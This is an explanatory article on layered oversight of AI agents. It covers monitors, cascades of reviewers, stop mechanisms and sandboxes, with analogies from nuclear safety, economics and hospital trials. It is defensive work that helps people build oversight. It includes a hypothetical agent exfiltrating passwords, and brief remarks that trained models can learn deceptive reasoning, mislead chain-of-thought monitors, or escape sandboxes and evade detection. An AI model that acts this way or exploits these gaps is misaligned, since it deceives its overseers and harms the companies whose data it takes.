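# Building layered AI oversight step by step when each layer depends on the others

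## What is layered AI oversight, and when does one layer need another?

Layered AI oversight is the practice of putting several safeguards, called oversight layers, around an AI system so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Some layers shape how the system behaves, some limit what it can access, and others detect bad behaviour, halt it or repair the damage. Layered oversight matters most for agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that people often supervise agents only now and then, and that a minor early error can grow into a serious action later in the run.

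Suppose a company leaves an AI agent running overnight to tidy up its code, and the agent starts copying passwords to an outside server. A monitor, here a second AI model that reads the agent's actions, detects this and sends an alert to an inbox. The monitor has worked as intended, but no one is on call and the company has not built a way to halt a run automatically, so the copying continues until staff arrive in the morning.

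### The layers in the order in which they act

Alignment training is the first layer, applied before anyone uses the system. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the method effective but warn that approval is a flawed proxy for good behaviour. A model trained too heavily for approval can become flattering or deceptive. Developers also train models to withstand known attacks, but this requires specific examples of the model going wrong, so even training depends on layers that detect failures.

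Containment limits what a badly behaved agent can do. A sandbox, for instance, is a closed computing environment from which an agent cannot post to the internet or edit files elsewhere. Of all the layers, containment comes closest to working alone, because it restricts the agent whether or not anyone is watching. But many useful tasks require access to things outside the sandbox, and Bengio and colleagues note that sandboxing does not always suit an agent that must act directly in the world. Developers therefore allow some outside access, and somebody has to monitor how the agent uses it.

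Monitoring covers what containment lets through. A monitor can inspect the requests a model receives, its outputs, its internal computations, or its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Bengio and colleagues also list what a system's operator can do after finding a risk: log it, flag it, filter or change the harmful content, shut the system down, or trigger a failsafe. Logging and flagging leave the agent free to carry on, whereas a filter that deletes harmful output both detects and prevents harm, so it is useful on its own from the first day.

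Training can also make monitoring less effective. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead. Its chain of thought is then less reliable evidence for a monitor that reads it. Different teams with different budgets may handle training and monitoring, but the training team's decisions still affect how well monitoring works.

After an alert, a person or another program investigates whether it is real. Diagrams often show this step as a single box labeled "human". Qi and colleagues describe some of what the step involves: channels for alerts, approvals and takeovers, with roles and escalation policies, and an audit log that lets people reconstruct what the agent did. Investigators also need time, and an agent may not leave them much. Bengio and colleagues observe that some decisions happen too quickly for human review, and that reviewers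 tend to trust an AI system more than they should, which psychologists call automation bias.

Once overseers detect a problem, they can prevent harm by stopping the agent. The stop mechanism may be a button, a script that withdraws the agent's access, or a rule that suspends the run when an alert arrives. It depends on detection because something has to trigger it, and on containment because a company can halt only the computers it controls. For example, once a developer openly releases a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, and Bengio and colleagues stress that the developer has no way to recall them all.

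Recovery comes last. Staff restore files, replace stolen passwords and return the system to an earlier state. Qi and colleagues include "rollback hooks" for this purpose among the safeguards that act while an agent runs. Recovery depends on a record of what the agent changed and on the run having ended, since an agent that is still running could delete the restored files again. The unread alert at ten past two helped only this layer, because it showed staff in the morning which passwords to replace.

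### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Relying on several layers is called defence in depth, originally a military term. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publication *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the term to the First World War. The French and German armies stopped relying on a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who broke through the first line still faced others.

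Nuclear engineers adopted the metaphor during the Second World War. At Hanford, in Washington State, where the United States produced plutonium for its first atomic weapons, they spoke of "lines of defense". These included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup systems for cooling and power. If the backup shutdown system failed, a "last ditch" device would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. In a 1957 report quoted by the NRC (2016), the US Atomic Energy Commission put the idea in a form that people still use. It wrote that even if a reactor core were destroyed, the public would face no hazard unless two further lines of defence also failed. Wellock finds the phrase "defense in depth" at Hanford in 1958 and in a 1965 letter to Congress about civilian reactors.

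The phrase has never been quite precise. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that the nuclear field had not always used or defined it consistently. The fullest statement is in the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), the work of an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It sets out five levels:

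1. prevention of abnormal operation, through cautious design and good construction;
2. control of abnormal operation and detection of failures;
3. safety systems that control an accident of a kind the designers planned for;
4. management of a severe accident, to stop it getting worse;
5. emergency response outside the plant, to reduce the effects of a radioactive release.

Each level takes effect if the one before it fails. AI oversight loosely resembles this list, with training near the top and recovery near the bottom. The advisory group also explains that engineers moved beyond the older idea of simply placing several barriers between the radioactive material and the environment because the barriers themselves need protection.

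The Swiss cheese picture came from the study of human error, and Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) trace its history in *Good and bad reasons*. James Reason, a British psychologist, was trying to explain how errors at different levels of an organisation combine into an accident. In 1987 John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a set of overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee proposed the cheese image in the early 1990s. Reason published the familiar version in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, for medical readers who knew less about human error research than people in aviation or nuclear power did.

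In that version, each slice is a barrier and each hole a weakness. As *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises it, the holes open and close at random, and harm follows when they line up. Critics have called the picture simplistic and too general. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it, partly because of an idea of Reason's that the drawing does not show well. He compared some weaknesses to pathogens in a body. They sit in the organisation for a long time before any accident, often because of managers' decisions, and people can find them in advance. An on-call rota with nobody on it at night is a weakness of this kind, and people can notice it before an agent misbehaves.

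AI researchers have adopted both the term "defence in depth" and the Swiss cheese diagram. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) contrasts defence in depth with the search for one extremely dependable technique, which it calls the unitary model of AI safety. It argues for layers because no known technique is dependable enough. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that developers were adopting the strategy, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. The report's February 2026 edition includes a Swiss cheese diagram and explains it with the example of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time, but together they substantially reduce the risk of infection.

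### Chains and parallel barriers

The disease example fits one arrangement of layers and misleads about another. A vaccine works on people who never wash their hands. Each measure can prevent an infection without help from the others, and engineers call such an arrangement parallel: any one barrier suffices. (The slices in the drawing stand one behind another, which makes the word confusing. "Parallel" describes the logic. A hazard has to get past all of the barriers, so a single sound one is enough to stop it.)

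Detection, investigation and stopping form a chain in which every step must work. Without a way to stop a run, even a perfect monitor can't prevent anything while the run lasts.

*The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* observes that the barriers protecting nuclear sites against theft and sabotage look like defence in depth but are not independent of one another. They provide detection or delay, and both have to connect to a response. A sensor on a fence alerts the guards to an intruder and the fence delays the intruder for some minutes, but a patient intruder still gets in if no guards come.

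On this view, the monitor that detected the passwords leaving would have made one slice of cheese only together with an engineer on call and a stop mechanism. A company that lists these as three safeguards is counting one barrier as three.

Practitioners can also overcount layers by mistaking a "donut" for Swiss cheese, as *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes. The donut is a single layer with a large hole in the middle, such as a model with instructions to behave. Further alignment training, fine-tuning or removing dangerous knowledge may shrink the hole, but the result is still one layer because these methods all change the same model.

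Real systems combine the two arrangements. A sandbox can work in parallel with a chain made up of a monitor, an investigator and a stop mechanism. The chain is needed only if the agent escapes the sandbox, and it may still catch the agent then. A chain can also include parallel parts, as when two engineers share the night shift so that one can answer if the other misses the call.

### Complements, substitutes and redundancy

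Economists call two things complements if each is worth more when the other is present. A torch and its batteries are an extreme case, since neither gives any light alone. The steps in an oversight chain are also complements, but they seldom depend on each other so completely. For example, a monitor whose alerts reach people only during office hours has some value in the daytime and much less at night.

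Two things are substitutes if each is less useful when the other is present. Someone who already has a good raincoat gains less from an umbrella. Parallel barriers are often substitutes. If a sandbox lets almost nothing out, a monitor on the outgoing traffic has little left to catch.

Redundancy means having more than one layer able to prevent the same harm. For example, a traveller with an early flight might set two alarm clocks. The second adds nothing on most mornings, but it wakes the traveller if the first one fails, unless both fail together, as they would if they ran off one socket and the power went out. Redundancy describes what a system contains, while "substitutes" describes parts that each become less valuable when the other is added. Redundant layers are usually substitutes, but a cautious designer may still want them.

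The paper on nuclear security notes that applying defence in depth only to detection, or only to delay, gives redundancy to that function alone. If ten monitors watch an agent but nobody is on call to stop it, detection is very redundant but the agent keeps running.

Two layers can be substitutes in one respect and complements in another. Containment and human review are substitutes in that both guard against a stolen password. But containment that only slows an agent down also gives the reviewer time to act, which makes the reviewer more valuable. Similarly, in a severe nuclear accident, a substantial period usually passes between the start of the accident and the point at which nobody can save the reactor core, according to the IAEA. Operators can use that period to intervene, but it is much less useful unless every team involved has prepared for it.

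### Who builds the first part?

Complementary layers are hard to build from nothing. If no engineers are on call, no one reads the monitor's alerts. Engineers on call without a monitor receive no alerts and have no reason to use a stop mechanism. Each team can correctly say that its part will be useful only once the others are built. If every team waits for that reason, the company builds none of the parts, even when the complete chain would be well worth its cost.

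In nuclear safety, the IAEA holds that having several elements of defence in depth does not justify running a plant with one of them missing, and that all of them should normally be available whenever the plant is producing power. Operators therefore don't have to work out what a partial system is worth, because nobody runs a plant at full power with one. AI developers, by contrast, already run their models, even though Bengio and colleagues describe the science of safeguards as still evolving and without established best practices. They have to decide what to build next while some parts are missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," and the literature gives developers little help in judging the value of each part.

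It is also hard to tell whether one part works before the others exist. A company can and should measure a monitor on recorded examples of good and bad behaviour. But once the monitor is in use, only investigation separates real alerts from false ones, so without investigators the company can't tell how reliable the alerts are. A stop mechanism that has never been triggered may have an undiscovered fault. Tests of single parts also miss faults in how the parts connect. The monitor that caught the agent at ten past two would have passed any test of its accuracy, but no such test would have shown that its alerts went to an inbox nobody read at night.

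## How much is one layer worth before the others exist?

A monitor's value depends on the rest of its chain, and a short calculation shows how strongly. Take all the harm that an AI system would do over a year if nobody oversaw it. A chain made up of a monitor, an investigator and a stop mechanism averts part of that harm:

share of harm averted = coverage × detection × probability of a stop in time

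Coverage is the share of the potential harm that arises where the monitor can see it. If an agent works partly through a logged tool and partly through an unlogged connection, the monitor covers only the logged part. Detection is the share of the visible harm that the monitor flags. The last term is the chance that a person or program stops the agent after an alert and before the harm occurs. This term depends partly on investigation, because a slow investigation delays the stop.

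### A worked example

Suppose the monitor covers half of the potential harm. The table shows the share of harm the chain averts when the monitor and the stop mechanism are each poor or good. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Stop in time: 0.1 | Stop in time: 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: 0.4 | 2% | 18% |
| Detection: 0.9 | 4.5% | 40.5% |

A company with a poor monitor and a poor stop mechanism averts 2% of the harm. Improving only the monitor adds 2.5 percentage points, and improving only the stop mechanism adds 16. Those gains total 18.5 points, but improving both adds 38.5, about twice as much. The extra 20 points come from cases that only the better monitor notices and only the better stop mechanism halts in time.

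The monitor's worth is hard to state because the better monitor adds 2.5 points while the stop mechanism is poor and 22.5 points once it is good. A team asking for money to build the monitor could defend either number, depending on what it assumes about the rest of the company.

Improving stopping alone averts more harm here than improving detection alone, partly because stopping has further to rise, from 0.1 rather than 0.4. An extra percentage point of stopping also applies to the 20% of harm that the company already sees and flags (0.5 × 0.4), while an extra point of detection applies to only 5% (0.5 × 0.1), because the company rarely stops what it detects. With stopping at 0.1 and coverage at 0.5, even a perfect monitor averts only 5% of the harm, and on the night when the agent copied the passwords it would have averted none.

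The formula does not require the steps to be independent, provided that the company measures each one among the cases that got through the previous step. Comparing cells of the table, however, also assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. In fact, a change to one step can help or hurt the others. A monitor that warns earlier leaves more time for a stop, while one that raises many false alarms uses up the investigators' time.

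### Adding a barrier beside the chain

Now suppose the company also has a sandbox that blocks 90% of the harm on its own. The good chain averts 40.5% of the remaining 10%, which is about 4 points of the original harm. Without the sandbox, the same chain averted 40.5 points with the same staff and running costs.

The sandbox averts 90 points of harm alone, but only about 53.5 more if the good chain is already in place. Each is worth about 36.5 points less when the other is present, because either one would avert that much of the same harm, and the company can avert it only once. The chain as a whole and the sandbox are therefore substitutes, even though the steps within the chain are complements.

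The chain reduces the remaining harm from 10 points to about 6, which may still be worth paying for. If the harm is a serious breach of customers' data, that reduction could easily justify a night shift. The estimate assumes that the chain works as well on harm that escapes the sandbox as on harm in general, but an agent that can get out of a sandbox may also be better than most at avoiding a monitor.

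### Kremer's O-ring theory

Economists have studied production chains with the same mathematics. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took the name from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind of component, the O-rings, malfunction. In his model a product needs several tasks, and a mistake in any of them can destroy most of its value. Expected output is

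E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α determines how much output rises with capital, and B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly with one unit of capital. Each q is a worker's skill, which Kremer defines as the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task. A worker with a skill of 0.95 might have a 5% chance of ruining the product, or might always introduce a flaw that reduces its value by 5%.

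Because the skills multiply, small differences in skill compound over a long chain. Ten tasks at 0.95 each preserve about 60% of the value, while ten at 0.99 preserve about 90%. Kremer used this to explain why modest differences in skill between countries might produce very large differences in income.

His main result is that people of similar skill end up working together in a competitive market. Raising one worker's skill adds more output when the other workers are skilled (mathematically, the cross derivative is positive), so firms that already have skilled workers bid the most for another one.

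The same logic applies to a company with two AI products that could do equal harm. It has a good monitor and a poor one, and a good response team and a poor one. The good ones succeed in 90% of cases and the poor ones in 10%. With full coverage, assigning the good monitor and the good team to the same product averts 81% of the harm from that product and 1% from the other, or 41% overall. Giving each product one good part and one poor part averts only 9% overall, though it looks fairer to the two product teams. The better assignment leaves one product almost unprotected, which is a reason to delay that product.

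Kremer makes two assumptions that fit oversight only in part. He assumes that different workers make mistakes independently, and that quantity cannot make up for quality, so a restaurant cannot replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. In oversight, quantity sometimes can make up for quality. If two engineers both receive every night call, and each independently answers half of them, at least one engineer answers 75% of the calls. A company can therefore strengthen a weak step by duplicating it.

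In a second version of the model, the tasks happen in sequence. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. A mistake at the end wastes more work than one at the beginning, so the most skilled people take the later stages. In an oversight chain, failing to stop a harmful action allows the same harm as failing to detect it, but also wastes the time people spent investigating the alert.

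A later paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, combines weak links with their opposite, superstars, in one model of a national economy. Inputs to production are complements, so a problem at any point can reduce output a great deal. But consumers can easily replace one final good with another, so the most productive industries matter disproportionately. Oversight has a similar structure, in which the worst step limits a chain and the best of several parallel barriers provides most of the protection.

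### Supermodularity

Multiplication is only one way for parts to be complements. The general condition is supermodularity. For two improvements that a company either makes or does not make, it requires that

value of both + value of neither ≥ value of the first alone + value of the second alone

In the worked example, the left side is 40.5 + 2 = 42.5 and the right side is 4.5 + 18 = 22.5. The 20-point difference is the gain that requires both improvements. For the sandbox and the good chain, the inequality is reversed, since 94 + 0 = 94 is less than 90 + 40.5 = 130.5.

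Milgrom and Roberts (1990) used this kind of reasoning in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing* to explain why firms were moving from mass production to flexible production and changing their technology, strategy and organisation together. Their method doesn't require choices to vary smoothly (differentiability) or returns to diminish in the regular way that lets a manager find the best plan through small adjustments (convexity). That suits oversight, where many decisions are all or nothing, such as whether to have an engineer on call at night.

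Suppose the company measures costs in the same unit as benefits, points of harm averted. The better monitor costs 10 and the better stop mechanism costs 35. Together they cost 45 but avert only 38.5 points of harm, so the company buys neither. If the price of the stop mechanism falls to 25, the pair costs 35 and the company buys both, even though the monitor's price has not changed. In general, when all the parts are complements and one becomes cheaper, the best plan includes at least as much of every part as before.

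This result assumes that the company can add to one part without taking from another. Under a fixed budget it can't, and a cheaper stop mechanism might draw money away from monitoring. The result also assumes that somebody compares whole plans. At prices of 10 and 25, the monitor alone loses 7.5 points and the stop mechanism alone loses 9, so a manager who approves one project at a time would reject both, even though the pair gains 3.5.

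*Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995), a study of working practices in the US steel industry, argues that firms can get stuck in this way. It draws on a model by the management scholar Daniel Levinthal in which a firm's profits have several separate peaks. Changing one or two policies does not help a firm on a low peak, so it tends to keep the policies it began with. Ichniowski and Shaw add that better information can overcome this, and that more firms should adopt the full set of changes as they learn what it is worth.

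### How a partial layer can increase harm

So far the worst that a weak layer could do was waste money. It can also increase harm if it changes how a developer uses the AI system. Exposure means how much a developer runs a system, and with how much access, while its safeguards are incomplete. If harm grows in proportion to exposure, then

harm = exposure × (1 − share averted)

If a developer's system would do 100 units of harm without oversight, a chain that averts 4.5% of that harm reduces it to 95.5 units. But if the developer feels reassured by the new monitor and runs twice as many agents, harm rises to 191 units, nearly double the amount with no monitor.

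The margin for error is very small when a chain is weak. With the 4.5% chain, an increase in exposure of about 4.7% cancels the whole benefit. With the 40.5% chain, exposure can rise by 68% before that happens, and with the same chain behind the sandbox, it can reach nearly seventeen times its original level. The weaker the safeguard, the riskier it is for a developer to treat it as permission to expand. These figures also assume that harm grows in proportion to exposure, which may be too generous, because an agent with access to a payment system can do kinds of harm that it could not do before.

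More exposure also brings benefits, and a developer could knowingly decide that they are worth the additional harm. The mistake is to increase exposure because the system seems safer when it hardly is. A monitor's alerts can also alarm the developer into reducing exposure. If the developer cuts exposure by a tenth, harm falls to about 86 units, and most of that improvement comes from the lower exposure rather than from runs the monitor helped to stop.

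Risk compensation is economists' term for the tendency to take more risk when protection improves. For example, a driver may go faster because the car has better brakes. The arithmetic cannot show how strongly AI developers respond in this way, so it has to be measured. Automation bias is a related problem, but it affects reviewers, whereas exposure depends on managers deciding how widely to use an AI system. A researcher could study those decisions by comparing how much access developers give their agents before and after installing a monitor, and checking whether developers without a new monitor expanded access just as quickly.

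### Work practices in steel finishing lines

The best-known workplace test of complementarity is *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997), which studied thirty-six steel finishing lines owned by seventeen companies. A finishing line unrolls large coils of steel, processes the sheet and rolls it up again, usually with a crew of seven or eight. The lines made the same product with very similar technology, so differences in machinery were less likely to explain differences in results. The study measured productivity by uptime, the percentage of scheduled time that a line ran.

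The researchers asked whether newer work practices raised uptime. These included problem-solving teams, incentive pay, job rotation, training, careful hiring and a promise of job security. Such practices probably depend on one another. For example, a worker who suggests a faster way to run the line may put a colleague out of a job, so teams are likely to produce more ideas when the company has promised not to dismiss people.

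Ichniowski and Shaw, in their own paper on the same lines, report the results from 2,190 monthly observations. They sorted the lines into four groups:

| Work practices | Lines in 1992 | Uptime compared with traditional lines |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional, with none of the main new practices | 6 | – |
| Communication with workers and limited teamwork | 15 | +2.4 points |
| Many of the new practices, usually with training and active teams | 11 | +3.6 points |
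| The full set | 4 | +6.2 points |

These gains are substantial given that average uptime was about 92%. Using cost data from one line, Ichniowski and Shaw estimated that moving from traditional practices to the full set was worth about $173,000 a month. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1995), a working-paper version of the study, reported that single practices adopted in isolation had no effect.

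That last finding is the strongest evidence here for complementarity. The table is weaker evidence. Each group has more practices than the one above it, so uptime would rise down the table even if every practice only added its own small benefit. To show that two practices are complements, a researcher needs to know what each does without the other, as well as what they do together. The table is somewhat encouraging for a company that cannot build everything at once, since a limited set of practices came with well over a third of the full gain.

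The evidence for the full set is weaker than for the two intermediate groups. When lines changed their practices during the study, the researchers could compare each line with its own past, with the same equipment and much the same workers. These comparisons showed gains of 2.5 and 3.5 points for the intermediate groups, close to the original estimates. But no line moved into the full set during the study, so the 6.2-point figure comes from comparing different lines. The four lines with the full set might have had other advantages that the researchers did not measure.

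### Why adoption data rarely settle the question

Companies' choices can suggest that practices are complementary, but they don't prove it. If two practices work better together, companies should tend to adopt both or neither. The steel lines fit this pattern. In 1992, four combinations of practices accounted for more than two-thirds of the lines, and many practices appeared together more often than they would by chance.

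But companies can adopt safeguards together for other reasons. Suppose that out of a hundred AI developers, fifty are rich and cautious and buy both a monitor and a sandbox, while the other fifty are neither and buy nothing. Monitors and sandboxes would then always appear together, even though they are often substitutes. The cautious developers would probably also have fewer incidents, partly because of other precautions that the data don't record.

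Something similar may have happened in steel. Ichniowski and Shaw found that the youngest plants were much more likely to have the new practices. A new plant has no old habits to overcome, which makes every new practice easier to introduce, and that alone could cause practices to cluster. Older lines tended to change when they faced closure, often under new managers, and both the threat of closure and the new managers can affect productivity in other ways.

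The opposite error is also possible. Complements may rarely appear together if the companies that find one cheap find the other expensive, or if most companies are still stuck with half a system. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1999) reports that by the end of the decade a majority of US plants had one or two features of the system common in Japan. Such widespread partial adoption is compatible with strong complementarity, because a plant may not know what it would gain from the whole system.

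*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* sets out the statistical problem more exactly. Companies know things about their own circumstances that researchers do not observe. If the hidden advantages of one practice tend to occur alongside those of another, common tests can give biased answers. The paper also shows that several tests can be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak confirmation.

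One remedy is to find an outside influence that changes the use of one practice for reasons unrelated to the other. *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity between Decentralization and Performance Pay* does this with Canadian firms. It uses regional differences in how steeply income tax rises with earnings, which affect how attractive performance pay is. It finds evidence that performance pay and giving employees more say over decisions are complements, assuming taxes don't influence decision-making by some other route. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of this literature, calls for studies of many elements together, not just pairs.

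### Hospital emergency teams

Random assignment avoids the problem of companies choosing their own practices. A large hospital trial used it to study a system that closely resembles an oversight chain. Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs before their hearts stop. A medical emergency team can treat them early, but only after ward staff notice the signs and call the team.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) randomly assigned twelve Australian hospitals to introduce such teams and eleven to continue as usual. Staff in the first group were to call the team if, for example, a patient's pulse fell below 40 or rose above 140, or if they were simply very worried. After these staff had four months of preparation, the study compared the two groups' combined rates of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to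 intensive care over six months.

Hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 calls for emergency help per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. The combined outcome rate hardly differed, at 5.31 per 1,000 with the teams and 5.86 without them, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Among patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%.

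Under the chain model, one explanation is that the hospitals had good response teams but too few alerts reached them. Suppose, for illustration, that a team prevents half of the bad outcomes when staff call it, and that staff call in 30% of cases. It would then prevent 15% of bad outcomes, or about 0.9 per 1,000 admissions. The trial could not have reliably detected an effect that small. Its 95% confidence interval ran from about 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 to about 1.9 more, so the teams could have been useful, useless or even slightly harmful. The outcome measure also makes the result harder to interpret, because a team that correctly sends a patient to intensive care may add to the count of unplanned admissions.

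*Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the plan for a later trial, gives a different explanation. Fewer than half of the patients who went urgently to intensive care had met the calling criteria, which suggests that the criteria missed many people at risk. Of the patients who did meet them, doctors in both groups of hospitals referred about 90% to intensive care staff, so patients could evidently get specialist help without a call to the new team. In the model's terms, the criteria had low coverage, and the ordinary referral system was a parallel barrier that left the new team with less to add.

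The two explanations lead to different decisions. If missed calls were the problem, a hospital should train its staff to call sooner. But if the existing referrals already provided most of the benefit, even perfect calling would add little.

Some later findings support the view that calls matter. *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events* reanalysed the trial's data and found fewer adverse events where a larger proportion of calls came early, before a cardiac arrest or death. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for twelve months rather than the trial's four. Its staff made 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, more than five times the trial's rate, and long-term mortality fell. Neither result comes from a randomised comparison of calling rates, and hospitals that call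 early may be better run in other ways.

The team may also have helped more where patients were in greater danger to begin with. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009) found that hospitals with more adverse events before the trial saw larger falls after introducing a team. For each additional event per 1,000 at the start, the reduction was about 0.6 greater. This would be expected if a new layer adds most where existing layers leave the most harm. But a hospital with an unusually bad two months will often improve anyway. Hospitals without teams showed a similar pattern for cardiac arrests, though not for the other outcomes, and a simpler comparison of high-rate and low-rate hospitals found no significant difference in the combined outcome. With only twelve hospitals in the team group, a few could strongly influence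 the result.

A direct test of complementarity would randomly assign wards to better alerts, a response team, both or neither. Individual studies have covered parts of that design. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested computer alerts that rarely sounded for patients who were not deteriorating. Telling a nurse about the risk did not improve outcomes. This trial is close to the cell of the table where detection improves but the response does not change.

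Studies of automated alerts to hospital response teams have had mixed results. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) covered about 2,100 patients before and 2,300 after a British hospital connected its monitoring equipment to such a team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 to 147, or from 8.1% to 6.5% of patients. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital might account for the fall. A medical commentary, *Effects of a Rapid Response System Driven by Real-time Automated Clinical Alerts*, discusses a study in which automated alerts seemed to add nothing to an existing response system. Many of the alerts were for patients who may not have been getting worse, and responding to them took staff time that could have been used elsewhere.

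## How does a crude monitor become useful in a chain?

AI developers face a more extreme version of the hospitals' problem with unnecessary alerts. Nearly all of an agent's sessions (single runs, from the first instructions to the end of the work) are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces far more false alerts than real ones.

A crude monitor is nearly useless if its alerts go straight to people. It becomes valuable when a slower, more careful check follows it, because that check then has far fewer sessions to read.

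### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A cheap monitor with 95% recall flags 95 of the harmful sessions. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flagged session in 527 is harmful. At ten minutes each, people would need more than 8,000 hours to read all the flagged sessions. If they had time for only 500 of them, chosen at random, they would find about one harmful session.

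Even so, the monitor cleared 95% of the sessions while missing five harmful ones. Harmful sessions are 19 times as common among the sessions it flagged as in the original million.

We can add two more stages. A reviewer, which is a larger AI model, reads everything the monitor flags. It has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. An investigator, which is an AI agent with access to more evidence, then examines everything the reviewer flags. It has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. These numbers are also illustrative.

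| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Also flagged by the reviewer | about 86 | about 500 | about 15% |
| Also flagged by the investigator | about 81 | about 10 | about 89% |

People now receive about 91 alerts, which they can read in two working days, and roughly nine in ten are real. Total recall falls to about 81% (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95) because each stage misses a few harmful sessions.

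None of the three stages could do this alone. If the reviewer read all one million sessions, it would flag 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. The investigator would flag 95 harmful ones and 19,998 harmless ones. Either way, fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions would be harmful.

The improvement follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall ÷ false alarm rate)

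The odds that a session is harmful start at about 1 to 10,000. A flag from the monitor multiplies them by 19, a flag from the reviewer by 90 and a flag from the investigator by 47.5. Together, the three flags multiply the odds by about 81,000, which raises them to about 8 to 1.

The order of the stages does not change that result, but it greatly affects the cost. Suppose the monitor costs 0.1% as much as the session it checks, the reviewer 50% as much, and the investigator ten times as much. The full chain then adds about 3% to the company's computing bill. Without the monitor, the reviewer would have to read every session, and the chain would add about 60%.

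Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, traces it to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on detecting objects in images. Their first layer needed little computation and quickly rejected the great majority of negative examples, so only the doubtful ones reached the layers that needed more. The paper also cites a 2023 proposal by Greenblatt and colleagues to combine a weak model the developer trusts, a stronger one it does not trust, and human reviewers. The combination performed much better than any one of them alone.

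### Setting the first stage

In a cascade, later stages can correct the monitor's false alarms but cannot recover the cases it misses, because those cases never reach them. A developer should therefore usually set the monitor to flag too much. Suppose the company makes it flag less, so that its false alarm rate falls to 1% and its recall to 80%. A higher share of the final alerts are then real, about 97%, but the chain misses about 32 harmful sessions instead of 19.

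These calculations assume that the stages' errors are independent among the harmful sessions and among the harmless ones. In practice, their false alarms probably overlap. If a security engineer asks an agent to test the company's own defences, the session will look like an attack to the monitor and perhaps to the reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly flags 10% of the harmless sessions that the monitor sends it, instead of 1%, the harmful share of the final alerts falls from 89% to 45%. The stages can also miss the same kinds of harmful sessions.

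The harmful share also depends on how often the agents misbehave. If better training cuts the number of harmful sessions from 100 to 10 per million, the same chain produces about eight real alerts and ten false ones. The chain works as well as before, but staff who judge it by its alerts may conclude it has got worse.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, or to stop responding, as false alarms accumulate. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) draws a comparison with cybersecurity analysts, who already have more alerts than they can handle. They face thousands a day, many of them false. The paper also reports that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout, though false alarms are unlikely to be the only cause.

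An extra stage can help people find more harmful sessions by reducing this fatigue, even though it lowers the recall they would achieve by examining every alert. Suppose the company has no investigator, so its staff receive about 585 alerts, of which 15% are real. If they grow tired of false alarms and properly examine only half, they find about 43 harmful sessions. With the investigator, which discards four or five harmful sessions, they receive 91 alerts and find 81 harmful sessions if they examine every alert.

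### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the longer cascade that the company uses to monitor its own models. The cascade has four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. These are small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI designed the probes to catch as many possible risks as they can, even if they raise some false alarms, much like the monitor in the example.

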